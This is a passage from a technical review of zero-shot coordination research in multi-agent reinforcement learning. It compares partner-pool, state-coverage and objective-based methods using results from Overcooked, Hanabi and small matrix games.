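PopGen came first in every game, though its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game and *Overcooked* was within the variation between runs. In *Overcooked*, the lead came mostly from one partner, which fills and starts the pot but never serves. With that partner, the PopGen agent scored 341 and the CoMeDi agent 81. The CoMeDi agent did better with the two partners that only serve soup, scoring 141 and 112, while the PopGen agent scored 53 with each.

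The *Overcooked* baselines also look weak. The self-play policies put onions in pots, but serving soup rounded to 0% of their task actions, so an agent trained with them had almost no experience with a partner that serves soup. For the maximum-entropy pool, Teiletche and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.005. In Zhao and colleagues' *Overcooked* tests, that weight barely changed the pool's entropy, although the two studies may have scaled their rewards differently.

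Teiletche and colleagues also tested the effect of variety alone. They kept the *Overcooked* pool at eight places and the training budget fixed, but varied the number of different programs from one to eight, filling any remaining places with copies. With one or two programs, every final agent scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the score with the hardest partner rose sharply, reaching an average of 39 at best. The average over all partners stopped improving after four programs.

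This is good evidence that variety itself helps, since the number of partners and the amount of training stayed the same. However, the early plateau may have more to do with the test than with variety. Each of the four held-out partners in *Overcooked* does only part of the job, so a pool with a few specialists can prepare an agent for all of them.

### Partners with human limits

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) base the differences between partners on the limits of human perception and movement. In their spacecraft-landing game, the agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, and neither can land the craft alone.

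Each simulated partner takes an average of 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and 60 to 80 milliseconds to act. It then pauses for another 120 to 150 milliseconds. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt, and some partners have sharper perception than others. Each partner learns to land as well as it can under its own limits. The final agent trains with 45 of these partners.

To see whether these partners play like people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people play the game alone. They then compared the groups on 22 features of play, such as how long players held each control. On their measure of distance between groups, the partners with human limits were 4.12 from the people, while agents without limits were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The limits made the partners more human overall, but not in how often they left both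 controls alone. People and the agents without limits did this about 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the partners with human limits.

The researchers then tested final agents with new partners of the kind they had trained with and with the three other kinds:

| Training partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
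| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One jointly trained partner | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the first group did better with other kinds of partner. But partners with human limits were the hardest for every agent to work with, so agents trained with them had more room to improve when they met anyone else. A fairer comparison uses only kinds of partner that neither agent had trained with. In that comparison, agents trained with human-limited partners did about as well as those from population-based training and fictitious co-play, and scored 27.5 points more than jointly trained agents. So the source of the pool's variety made little difference with artificial partners. A planned study with 100 people will test whether it matters with humans.

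### Partners that know several conventions

Partners in most pools each stick to one convention, so the final agent learns to follow. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that this can cause problems if a real partner can also adapt. The two may settle on a poor convention even when both know a better one, or each may wait for the other to start.

The method first trains many self-play policies and uses the cross-play matrix to group them by convention. It then trains a second set of partners, each a best response to policies from only some of the groups. One of these partners might be able to follow conventions A and C but not B. The final agent trains with both sets. To do well, it has to try a better convention and abandon it if the partner doesn't follow.

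Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three games: matching a partner's choice over 20 rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and building an object by taking turns with different tools. The table shows scores when each convention has a different value, as percentages of each game's range. A score of 100 is impossible because many partners know only the less valuable conventions.

| Game | Partners | Fictitious co-play | ConventionPlay |
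|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | One convention | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching | Several conventions | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | One convention | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | Several conventions | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building | One convention | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Building | Several conventions | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Trying out other conventions takes time. With a partner that knew only the least valuable convention in the matching game, the ConventionPlay agent took three to six rounds to adopt it, while most other agents took one to three. When all conventions were equally good, the method had no consistent advantage.

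The test partners that knew several conventions were made by the same method as the training partners, although they learned from different policies. This similarity favours ConventionPlay. But ConventionPlay also did better than the other methods with hand-programmed adaptive partners, so the similarity cannot explain the whole gain.

### Recognising a partner during play

A varied pool helps only if the agent can tell its partners apart in time to respond. In the ten-lever game, even an agent that trained with all ten kinds of partner would average only 0.1 points in a single round. Over 20 rounds with the same partner, it could see which lever the partner chose first and copy that choice from then on, averaging 19.1 points in total.

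To do this, the agent needs a memory of the episode. Many methods use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They train it to maximise its average score over the pool,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi,\pi')\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool. The agent does not receive its partner's identity, but it scores higher if its network learns to infer the partner's habits from what has happened so far. ConventionPlay strengthens this by also training part of the system to predict which partner is playing.

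Other methods train several final agents. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* trains a best response to each group of similar partners and uses a classifier to choose among these responses during play. Powell and colleagues train a TrajeDi pool for each of several modified reward functions, then let the resulting agents vote on every action, which is simpler than using a classifier but does not identify the partner.

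Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) do without a pool of partners in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. Their program estimates what a partner can do by guessing a set of abilities, planning how a team with those abilities would do the task, and comparing the plan with what happened. It can reuse the estimate in later tasks, but it needs the goal and a model of the task. In 225 *Overcooked* episodes from 15 people, human play often differed from the program's single plan, and comparing it with several plausible plans gave substantially better estimates.

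### Cooperation when interests conflict

Selfish agents can also come to treat each other differently when they have to work out who the other player is. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for 100 rounds. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

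Each learning agent played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a randomly generated opponent. Each of these opponents had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents did not know which opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with another learning agent, or if they met both kinds of opponent but received information about their opponent at the start of each episode.

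Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, each of which they tested separately. Agents trained with varied opponents learn to adapt within an episode. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, in which the other player rewards them just enough to keep them cooperating on unfair terms. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

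The learning agents still updated alongside each other, so learning at the same pace did not prevent cooperation once they also met other opponents. Variety alone was not enough, because the agents that received information about their opponents met an equally varied set and still defected. These findings come from one small game, and the fixed opponents remembered only a single round.

### Whether the pool resembles real partners

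The main objection to designed pools is that nobody knows whether they resemble the partners that an agent will meet. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on an agent's score with a person, but only if someone in the pool plays almost as that person does. Sarkar and colleagues face a similar problem. They show that a new partner $\pi_n$ improves the pool's coverage by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\big[J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \max_{k<n}J(\pi_n,\pi_k)\big],$$

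where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability of meeting such a partner after training. The part in brackets is CoMeDi's incompatibility objective with $\alpha = 1$. Since $p(\pi_n)$ is unknown, the objective leaves it out, and training may spend as much effort on a convention that nobody uses as on a common one.

Sarkar and colleagues' study with people suggests how much this matters. They examined 5,000 moments of play and found 2,349 that clearly matched one of the pool's eight conventions. Half of these matched the first convention, which was the self-play policy, 25% matched the third and 15% the eighth, while three conventions matched almost none. But no one followed a single convention throughout, so an agent trained only with the first would often have been unprepared.

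ConventionPlay also has to make an assumption about $p$, which is that a partner is equally likely to follow any convention. In one test, self-play had found some conventions far more often than others, and giving each convention equal weight in training raised the final agent's score by up to 40%. But the test partners were also spread evenly over the conventions. If most real partners used the convention that self-play finds most often, equal weights could lower the score.

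Human studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Sarkar and colleagues show that a pool can be useful without closely matching people. Both studies used *Overcooked*, however, and none of the newer pools from PopGen, ConventionPlay or Simmons and colleagues has yet produced results with a human partner.

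## The case that agents lack varied situations, not varied partners

Researchers use partner pools because they think agents need to meet more kinds of partner. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents in *Overcooked*, the most popular test game, mainly lack experience of enough situations. The usual term is state coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible situations appears in the training data.

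A stranger may cook the same way as the agent's usual partner but arrive two steps later, or put a plate on a different counter. These differences are harmless in themselves, but they can lead to a state the agent has never seen, where it may fail even though its plan is compatible with the stranger's.

Gessler and colleagues saw this when they played with published *Overcooked* agents in Cramped Room, the simplest of the five standard kitchens, where either player can do every step of the job. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they could already do every remaining step.

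The argument is strongest for games in which every player can see the full state. An agent could then work out good ways to finish the game from the current state, without knowing its partner's history. Two such agents would fail only if they chose plans that clashed immediately. So an agent that played well from every state should cope with most strangers, even if it had trained only with itself.

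### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which strangers fail although no convention is at stake. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob sees only which of $2N$ light bulbs comes on, and has to name the animal. Both earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. If Alice presses button $a$, the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a + b,$$

where $b$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Even numbers always mean cat and odd numbers always mean dog, so Bob can be right every time without knowing anything about Alice's habits.

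Agents trained in ten pairs with independent Q-learning did well with their own partners but failed with unfamiliar ones. If there are ten buttons and Alice has settled on button 3, Bob practises with only two of the 20 bulbs and has little reason to learn about the others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

The Button Game shows that a cross-play gap can arise without clashing conventions, but the fix was still a more varied partner. Lighting bulbs at random would presumably have worked too. In ordinary training, though, Alice's habits determine which bulbs Bob sees, so a lack of varied partners also means a lack of varied situations. The game also differs from the ten-lever game in that each bulb has one correct answer whoever Alice is, whereas the correct lever depends on the partner.

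### Starting from other pairs' situations

To find out how much of the gap in *Overcooked* has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO in ordinary self-play and another ten with a changed starting point:

1. The ten agents play with one another in every pairing, and the program stores every tenth state.
2. Each agent trains in self-play, but every episode starts from a state drawn at random from the store.
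3. After a tenth of the training, the program empties the store and the process repeats with the improved agents.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps, and no agent ever trained with an agent from another run. The table shows average scores, where each soup is worth 20 points:

| Kitchen | Self-play score, ordinary | Cross-play score, ordinary | Gap | Self-play score, added states | Cross-play score, added states | Gap |
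|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In the three kitchens where strangers had done badly, every pair delivered some soup with the added states, whereas some pairs had previously delivered none. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap, and that the original *Overcooked* is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

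The gap shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. The Coordination Ring figure understates the improvement, because strangers there scored more than twice as much as before. The gap stayed large partly because about half of the agents found faster ways to work with their own partners. Still, Gessler and colleagues think Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, so some of the remaining gap may come from conventions.

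If this argument is right about *Overcooked*, the successes of partner pools in that game need to be re-examined. Fictitious co-play, for example, may have helped mainly because its less skilled partners left onions and plates in unusual places.

### What the added states contain

The added start states change which situations the agents train in, but each partner is still a copy of the agent, so the agent never sees how a stranger would act next. The experiment is therefore a good test of how much varied situations can help without new partners.

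But the situations came from mixed pairs. An agent might start an episode just after two strangers had blocked each other in a corridor, so its data included the results of interactions that self-play would rarely produce. Qiu and colleagues had argued that agents need to learn from more kinds of interaction, and this experiment is consistent with that. It suggests that agents can get much of the benefit of varied partners without meeting them, by starting from the states those partners lead to.

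The agents tested together had also filled the store through their play, so each had practised from situations that its test partners created earlier in training. Sharing a store could have made the ten agents more alike, although they never played together during an update. In the strict version of zero-shot coordination, separate runs cannot share data this way. Testing with held-out partners would better show how far the benefit extends.

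It is also unclear how much the source of the states matters. Starting in the middle of an episode gives agents more practice with its later stages, and self-play scores rose in two of the kitchens. Comparing these agents with others that start from their own stored states would show how much of the gain depends on mixed pairs.

### Kitchens where one player knows the recipe

Gessler and colleagues then designed a harder benchmark, also called OvercookedV2. Each player sees only two cells in every direction, and starting positions are random. There are two possible recipes, and a sign shows which one the customer wants. In the new kitchens, only one player can see the sign, so the other has to learn the recipe from that player. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

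There are three kinds of kitchen, each with a simpler and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed player can press a button that shows the recipe to both players, but doing so incurs a penalty. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the players learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to agree on signals as they play. In Demo Cook, the informed player can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

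The table compares cross-play scores for four training methods. Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, here randomly swaps the two ingredients in what each agent sees during training, so that neither can become an arbitrary signal. Fictitious co-play uses a pool of eight agents with three saved versions of each.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Added start states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
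| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Agents trained with added start states scored between 137 and 192 with their own partners, but below zero with strangers in four of the six kitchens. The gap between the two scores narrowed noticeably in only three kitchens. In one of these, the wide Test-Time Protocol kitchen, it fell from 220 to 142, mainly because the agents did worse with their own partners.

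The recordings help explain the failures. Self-play agents learned to signal the recipe by, for example, placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners did not know these signals, so they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Training from more starting states does not fix this, because the agent still learns what the signal means from a copy of itself.

The exception is the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where adding start states cut the gap from 138 to 54. A player can learn something about the recipe from an ingredient in the pot, whatever habits the two players have learned, much as it can from a bulb in the Button Game. But the gap in the wide version hardly changed, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

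Fictitious co-play had the highest cross-play score in all four kitchens without a demonstration, which suggests that varied partners matter more when signals are arbitrary. But its best score was only 46 points, little more than two correct soups are worth, and scores varied widely between pairs. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger pool might do better. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) compares results from coding agents with these baselines.

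### One partner and many kitchens

Changing the kitchen is another way to widen the range of situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single agent in self-play on a vast number of generated layouts. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[J_m(\pi,\pi)\big],$$

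where $m$ is a layout drawn from the set $\mathcal{M}$ and $J_m$ is the score on that layout. A partner pool varies the second policy in $J$ and keeps the layout fixed. CEC does the opposite.

Jha and colleagues first tried this on a small grid in a game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides and earn points when they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, each player is equally far from both squares, so which player takes which square is a matter of convention. Agents trained on this version by self-play failed with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained by fictitious co-play did better, but they failed when the squares moved.

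CEC agents trained with the squares and starting positions placed at random and never saw the fixed version. When paired with strangers on that version, they scored 0.931, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. This result goes further than the Button Game because here the players have to settle on a convention. The CEC agents probably did well because they learned to watch each other, since a rule such as "always go up" is useless when the squares keep moving. Agents without a memory of the episode never reached a positive score even in training, which fits this explanation.

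The advantage was smaller in a version with both pink and green squares, which gives the players four equally good solutions. On the fixed layout, CEC agents scored 0.404 with strangers, compared with 0.251 for fictitious co-play and 0.083 for self-play. More conventions may make it harder to coordinate with a stranger, though the task may also be harder to learn.

For *Overcooked*, the researchers wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, plates and serving counters along them, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ layouts. They compared CEC with self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and teaches it to predict its partner's actions. Each method trained for three billion steps. Every method except CEC trained on the standard kitchens.

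CEC agents still had the highest average cross-play score in the standard kitchens. On 100 new layouts, agents trained by fictitious co-play or E3T scored zero. However, CEC's test kitchens were somewhat familiar to its agents, because training used the same walls and excluded a layout only if its pots, plates, onions and serving counters all matched those of a test kitchen.

A high cross-play score can also mean that every run learned the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from different methods. They used the scores to simulate a population in which higher-scoring methods become more common, and it moved towards CEC or a version of CEC with extra training on one kitchen. The extra training improved cross-play in that kitchen but made the agents worse on new layouts.

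Eighty people played with the agents, half in the Coordination Ring kitchen and half in Counter Circuit. They scored higher with CEC agents than with agents trained by fictitious co-play or self-play, but highest with E3T, which had trained in the kitchen being tested. They still rated CEC as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable than E3T, and collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues point out that an agent that adapts to a poor player may score lower than one that does most of the work itself.

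### A less favourable comparison

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained several of the same methods again with ten seeds each. The first three columns of cross-play scores are for existing methods, and the last is for their own:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
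| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

In Kang and colleagues' comparison, fictitious co-play beat CEC in three of the four kitchens, although the difference in Cramped Room was small. They followed the published CEC code and trained CEC for three billion steps. They trained fictitious co-play for only 30 million, whereas Jha and colleagues had trained both methods for the same number of steps. The reversal of Jha and colleagues' result may therefore come from how the partner pool was trained, and the claim that varied layouts beat varied partners does not yet hold across implementations.

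The self-play results also differ from those of Gessler and colleagues. The gap between self-play and cross-play was 66 points instead of 2 in Cramped Room, and 190 instead of 61 in Forced Coordination. Kang and colleagues used networks with memory and trained them for longer, and either difference could have contributed to the larger gaps. These details may also affect how much of the gap poor state coverage explains.

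State blocking uses changes in the situation to create different partners. During training, partners lose reward for coming near a chosen state, as if there were an obstacle there, so they learn other ways to do the job. The main agent trains in the ordinary kitchen with these partners and with copies of itself. Removing the specially trained partners from its training cut its cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38. An unusual environment can thus help an agent that never experiences it, if it changes how the agent's partners behave. The method's lead is probably somewhat overstated, because Kang and colleagues tuned its main settings separately for each kitchen.

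### Earlier work on both kinds of variety

Several years earlier, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) had measured the two kinds of variety separately in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on between one and 10,000 generated levels in four games: *Overcooked*, Capture the Flag, a traffic game and a game about sharing apples that can be overharvested. In all four, scores on 100 new levels improved as the number of training levels grew, and the difference between scores on training levels and new ones almost disappeared at about 1,000 training levels.

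Separate runs on a single level varied the number of agents learning together from one to eight, or up to 16 in Capture the Flag. Larger groups showed more varied behaviour in every game, but they produced better agents only in *Overcooked* and Capture the Flag. In those two games, going from one agent to two helped most, and further increases helped progressively less. In the traffic and apple games, the added variety made no significant difference.

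These experiments cannot show which kind of variety helps more, because the researchers used new levels to test agents trained on varied levels, but a familiar level to test agents trained with varied partners. Some of their other pairings did point towards CEC's later result. When agents from different groups played *Overcooked* together on a level they all knew, the best pairs had trained on 100 to 1,000 levels.

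Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, combined the two kinds of variety for two-player games with opposed interests. They chose training cases by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. In this example from their work, the columns are levels and the rows are opponents:

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
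| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that picked the level and opponent separately would choose level 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. Together they give a regret of only 0.4, while the agent's greatest weakness, opponent A on level 1, gives 0.6. This can happen if, for example, an opponent that attacks head-on is most dangerous in an open arena, while a defensive one is harder to beat among winding corridors.

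MAESTRO therefore stores older versions of the agent as opponents and keeps a separate list of difficult levels for each. In Laser Tag and a car-racing game, its agents did better on new levels than agents trained with six methods that chose levels and opponents independently. They also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level. Both games are competitive, though, and training against the hardest opponents does not necessarily teach an agent to follow a stranger's convention.

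### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues tried to add partner variety to CEC by making the training partner partly random, as E3T does. In the standard kitchens, the average cross-play score fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination needed larger networks and more training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues later reported a version that works, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They build a partner pool from CEC agents, using the method of fictitious co-play, and train a new agent with these partners on generated layouts. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

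The first test was a foraging game with two goals, in which both players must go to the same one. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. CEC coped with new goal positions, but its score dropped with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as CECP. Varied layouts had taught the agents to find the goals, but agents from separate training runs still differed in how they chose between the two goals.

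In *Overcooked*, trained CEC agents also had different habits in the same situation. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Across the five standard kitchens, the average difference between their choices of action was 0.299 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, close to the 0.309 for a fictitious co-play pool. Not every difference in action is a clash of conventions, but these figures are evidence against the idea that enough varied situations will lead all agents to play alike.

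CECP scored higher than CEC in cross-play, in the standard kitchens and on 100 new layouts. It also scored higher when playing with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where it beat CEC and four methods trained in those kitchens with varied partners. Participants found it more adaptive and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which scored highest with people in the earlier study by Jha and colleagues.

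CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task, so the partners may not account for all of its gain over CEC. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. Training the partners also takes a lot of extra compute, and a CEC agent given the same total compute might achieve part of the gain.

More direct evidence of what the partners contribute comes from the agents' internal activity and behaviour. From a CECP agent's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. The classifier could not do this for a CEC agent. CECP agents also acted differently depending on their partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, an agent holds an onion while one pot needs one more and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner,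 the agent usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, since the partner will probably bring the other. With a less skilled partner, it tends to walk to the pot that needs only one, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

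## The case that the training objective is at fault

More varied partners and situations change the data agents learn from. Another explanation is that the training objective is at fault. Self-play counts only the return with training partners, so it can reward arbitrary conventions that strangers don't share. It can also reward leaving the work to a reliable partner, which fails when the next partner is less reliable.

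### A game with two incompatible solutions

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the problem of conventions with a small game. Two players choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table:

| Player 1 ↓ / Player 2 → | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
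| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Players who train together can earn 2 by both choosing action 1 or both choosing action 2. Nothing in the game favours either solution, so about half of all training runs should settle on each. When players from different runs meet, they earn 2 if their runs chose the same action and −2 if not, so they average 0. If everyone chose action 3, every pair would earn 1.

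Suppose both players choose action 1 with probability $x$ and action 2 with probability $y$. Their self-play return is then

$$J = 2(x-y)^2 + 1 - (x+y)^2.$$

The first term rewards the players for preferring one of the first two actions to the other, and it is large enough to make action 3 a poor choice in self-play. Without this term, the players would do best to play action 3 every time.

Players who knew all nine rewards exactly would still score highest in self-play with action 1 or action 2, so more data about the game cannot solve the problem. In the Button Game, by contrast, Bob failed with strangers because he had not practised with most of the light bulbs.

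### Scoring a policy against relabelled partners

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes the reward for such preferences. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. The three-action game has two: keep the labels as they are, or swap actions 1 and 2. Other-Play maximises the average return with a relabelled partner,

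$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set of symmetries $\Phi$.

If both players always choose action 1, the relabelled partner chooses actions 1 and 2 half the time each, so the score is $(2-2)/2 = 0$. Relabelling does not affect action 3, which still scores 1. More generally, the relabelled partner chooses actions 1 and 2 equally often, however often the policy chooses each one, so the term $2(x-y)^2$ disappears from the objective. This leaves $1-(x+y)^2$, which is highest when both players always choose action 3.

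In practice, Other-Play gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every episode and otherwise trains them as in ordinary self-play. In a variant of the ten-lever game, one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play agents avoid that lever, but strangers who choose at random among the other nine earn only 0.11 on average. Other-Play agents all chose the 0.9 lever, so they earned 0.9 with strangers too.

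Hu and colleagues also tested the method in Hanabi. In this card game, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and the team has to play the cards of each colour in order. A hint reveals which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs:

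| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card could be played or discarded. It has nothing to do with symmetry, yet it raised the cross-play score more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with both Other-Play and the extra task, and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

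### Relabelling as a source of varied partners

Other-Play changes the objective, but in effect it also changes the partners, because it trains an agent with a pool made by relabelling one policy. Hu and colleagues prove that the Other-Play score equals the return of two players who each pick at random from all the relabelled versions of their policy.

An ordinary partner pool could also solve the three-action game. If half the partners always choose action 1 and half always choose action 2, the best response is action 3. But if a share $p$ choose action 1, choosing it too earns $4p-2$ on average, which is more than the 1 earned by action 3 once $p$ exceeds three quarters. With a pool of four self-play runs, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four settled on the same action, in which case the final agent would learn that action too.

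If conventions are the problem, training with varied partners can help, provided the pool represents the competing conventions fairly evenly. Longer training with the same partner would only strengthen the convention the agents already share.

Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents in Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores. K-level reasoning, which starts with a random player and trains each level as a best response to the one below, also scored below 2.5 in cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later reported competitive results from training all the levels at the same time, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to how the levels were trained.

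### Conventions that relabelling misses

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Cui and colleagues note are computationally hard to find. *Expected Return Symmetries* presents a method for learning them, but Forkel and colleagues point out that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the method may miss some.

Programmers can miss symmetries too. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, raised Other-Play's cross-play score in the simple Demo Cook kitchen from 47 to 116.8, mainly by centring each agent's view on that agent. With the original view, agents had also developed conventions based on fixed positions in the kitchen, and swapping ingredients does not prevent such conventions.

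Some conventions do not depend on a symmetry. One Other-Play agent in Hanabi used any colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours cannot remove this convention, because the hint means the same thing whatever the colour. Other-Play does seem robust to differences in implementation, at least in Yokai, where Wolski and colleagues varied these details with little effect on cross-play scores.

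### Taking a partner's actions literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents arbitrary conventions without a list of symmetries. The agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ while assuming that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and that all future actions will come from $\pi_1$.

If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green, because a random player might have given the same hint whether or not the card was playable. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) calls this "grounded" play. The agent can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts they reveal. Repeating the training with $\pi_1$ as the starting policy produces a level-2 agent, which can infer that its partner probably had a reason for choosing a particular hint.

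In turn-based games, the method has exactly one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separate runs should arrive at the same policy. This guarantee does not hold in the three-action game, where players make a single simultaneous move. Because there are no past actions to reinterpret, the method is identical to self-play.

One remedy is to have the players move in turn without seeing each other's choice. The second player assumes the first moved at random, so it expects to earn $1/3$ from action 1 or 2, and $1$ from action 3. It chooses action 3, and the pair earns $1$ whatever the first player does.

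In two-player Hanabi, level-1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76, while Other-Play agents with the same kind of network scored 24.14 and 21.77. With a partner that imitated human play, the level-4 agents averaged 16.76 and the Other-Play agents 8.55. The level-4 agents trained without a partner pool, so closing a large cross-play gap does not always require varied partners.

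### Making training more random

Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary independent PPO can also produce compatible agents if the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ is much higher than usual. This coefficient sets the weight of PPO's entropy bonus, which is normally small and keeps agents trying different actions.

In the three-action game, the bonus works against the term $2(x-y)^2$, which rewards players for favouring action 1 or action 2. When $\alpha$ is small, training can end at either of two solutions. If both players use the same probabilities, they merge into a single solution with $x=y$ at about $\alpha = 1.10$. This agrees with the experiments of Forkel and colleagues, who found the change between 1.0 and 1.2.

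At this point, each player chooses action 3 about 45% of the time and each other action about 27% of the time. The pair earns only 0.70 on average because the players still act randomly. After training, the program can make each player "greedy", which means the player always takes its most probable action. Both then choose action 3 and earn 1.

Greedy choice works because of how the solution ranks actions. At the solution, the probability of an action is proportional to

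$$\exp\big(Q(a)/\alpha\big),$$

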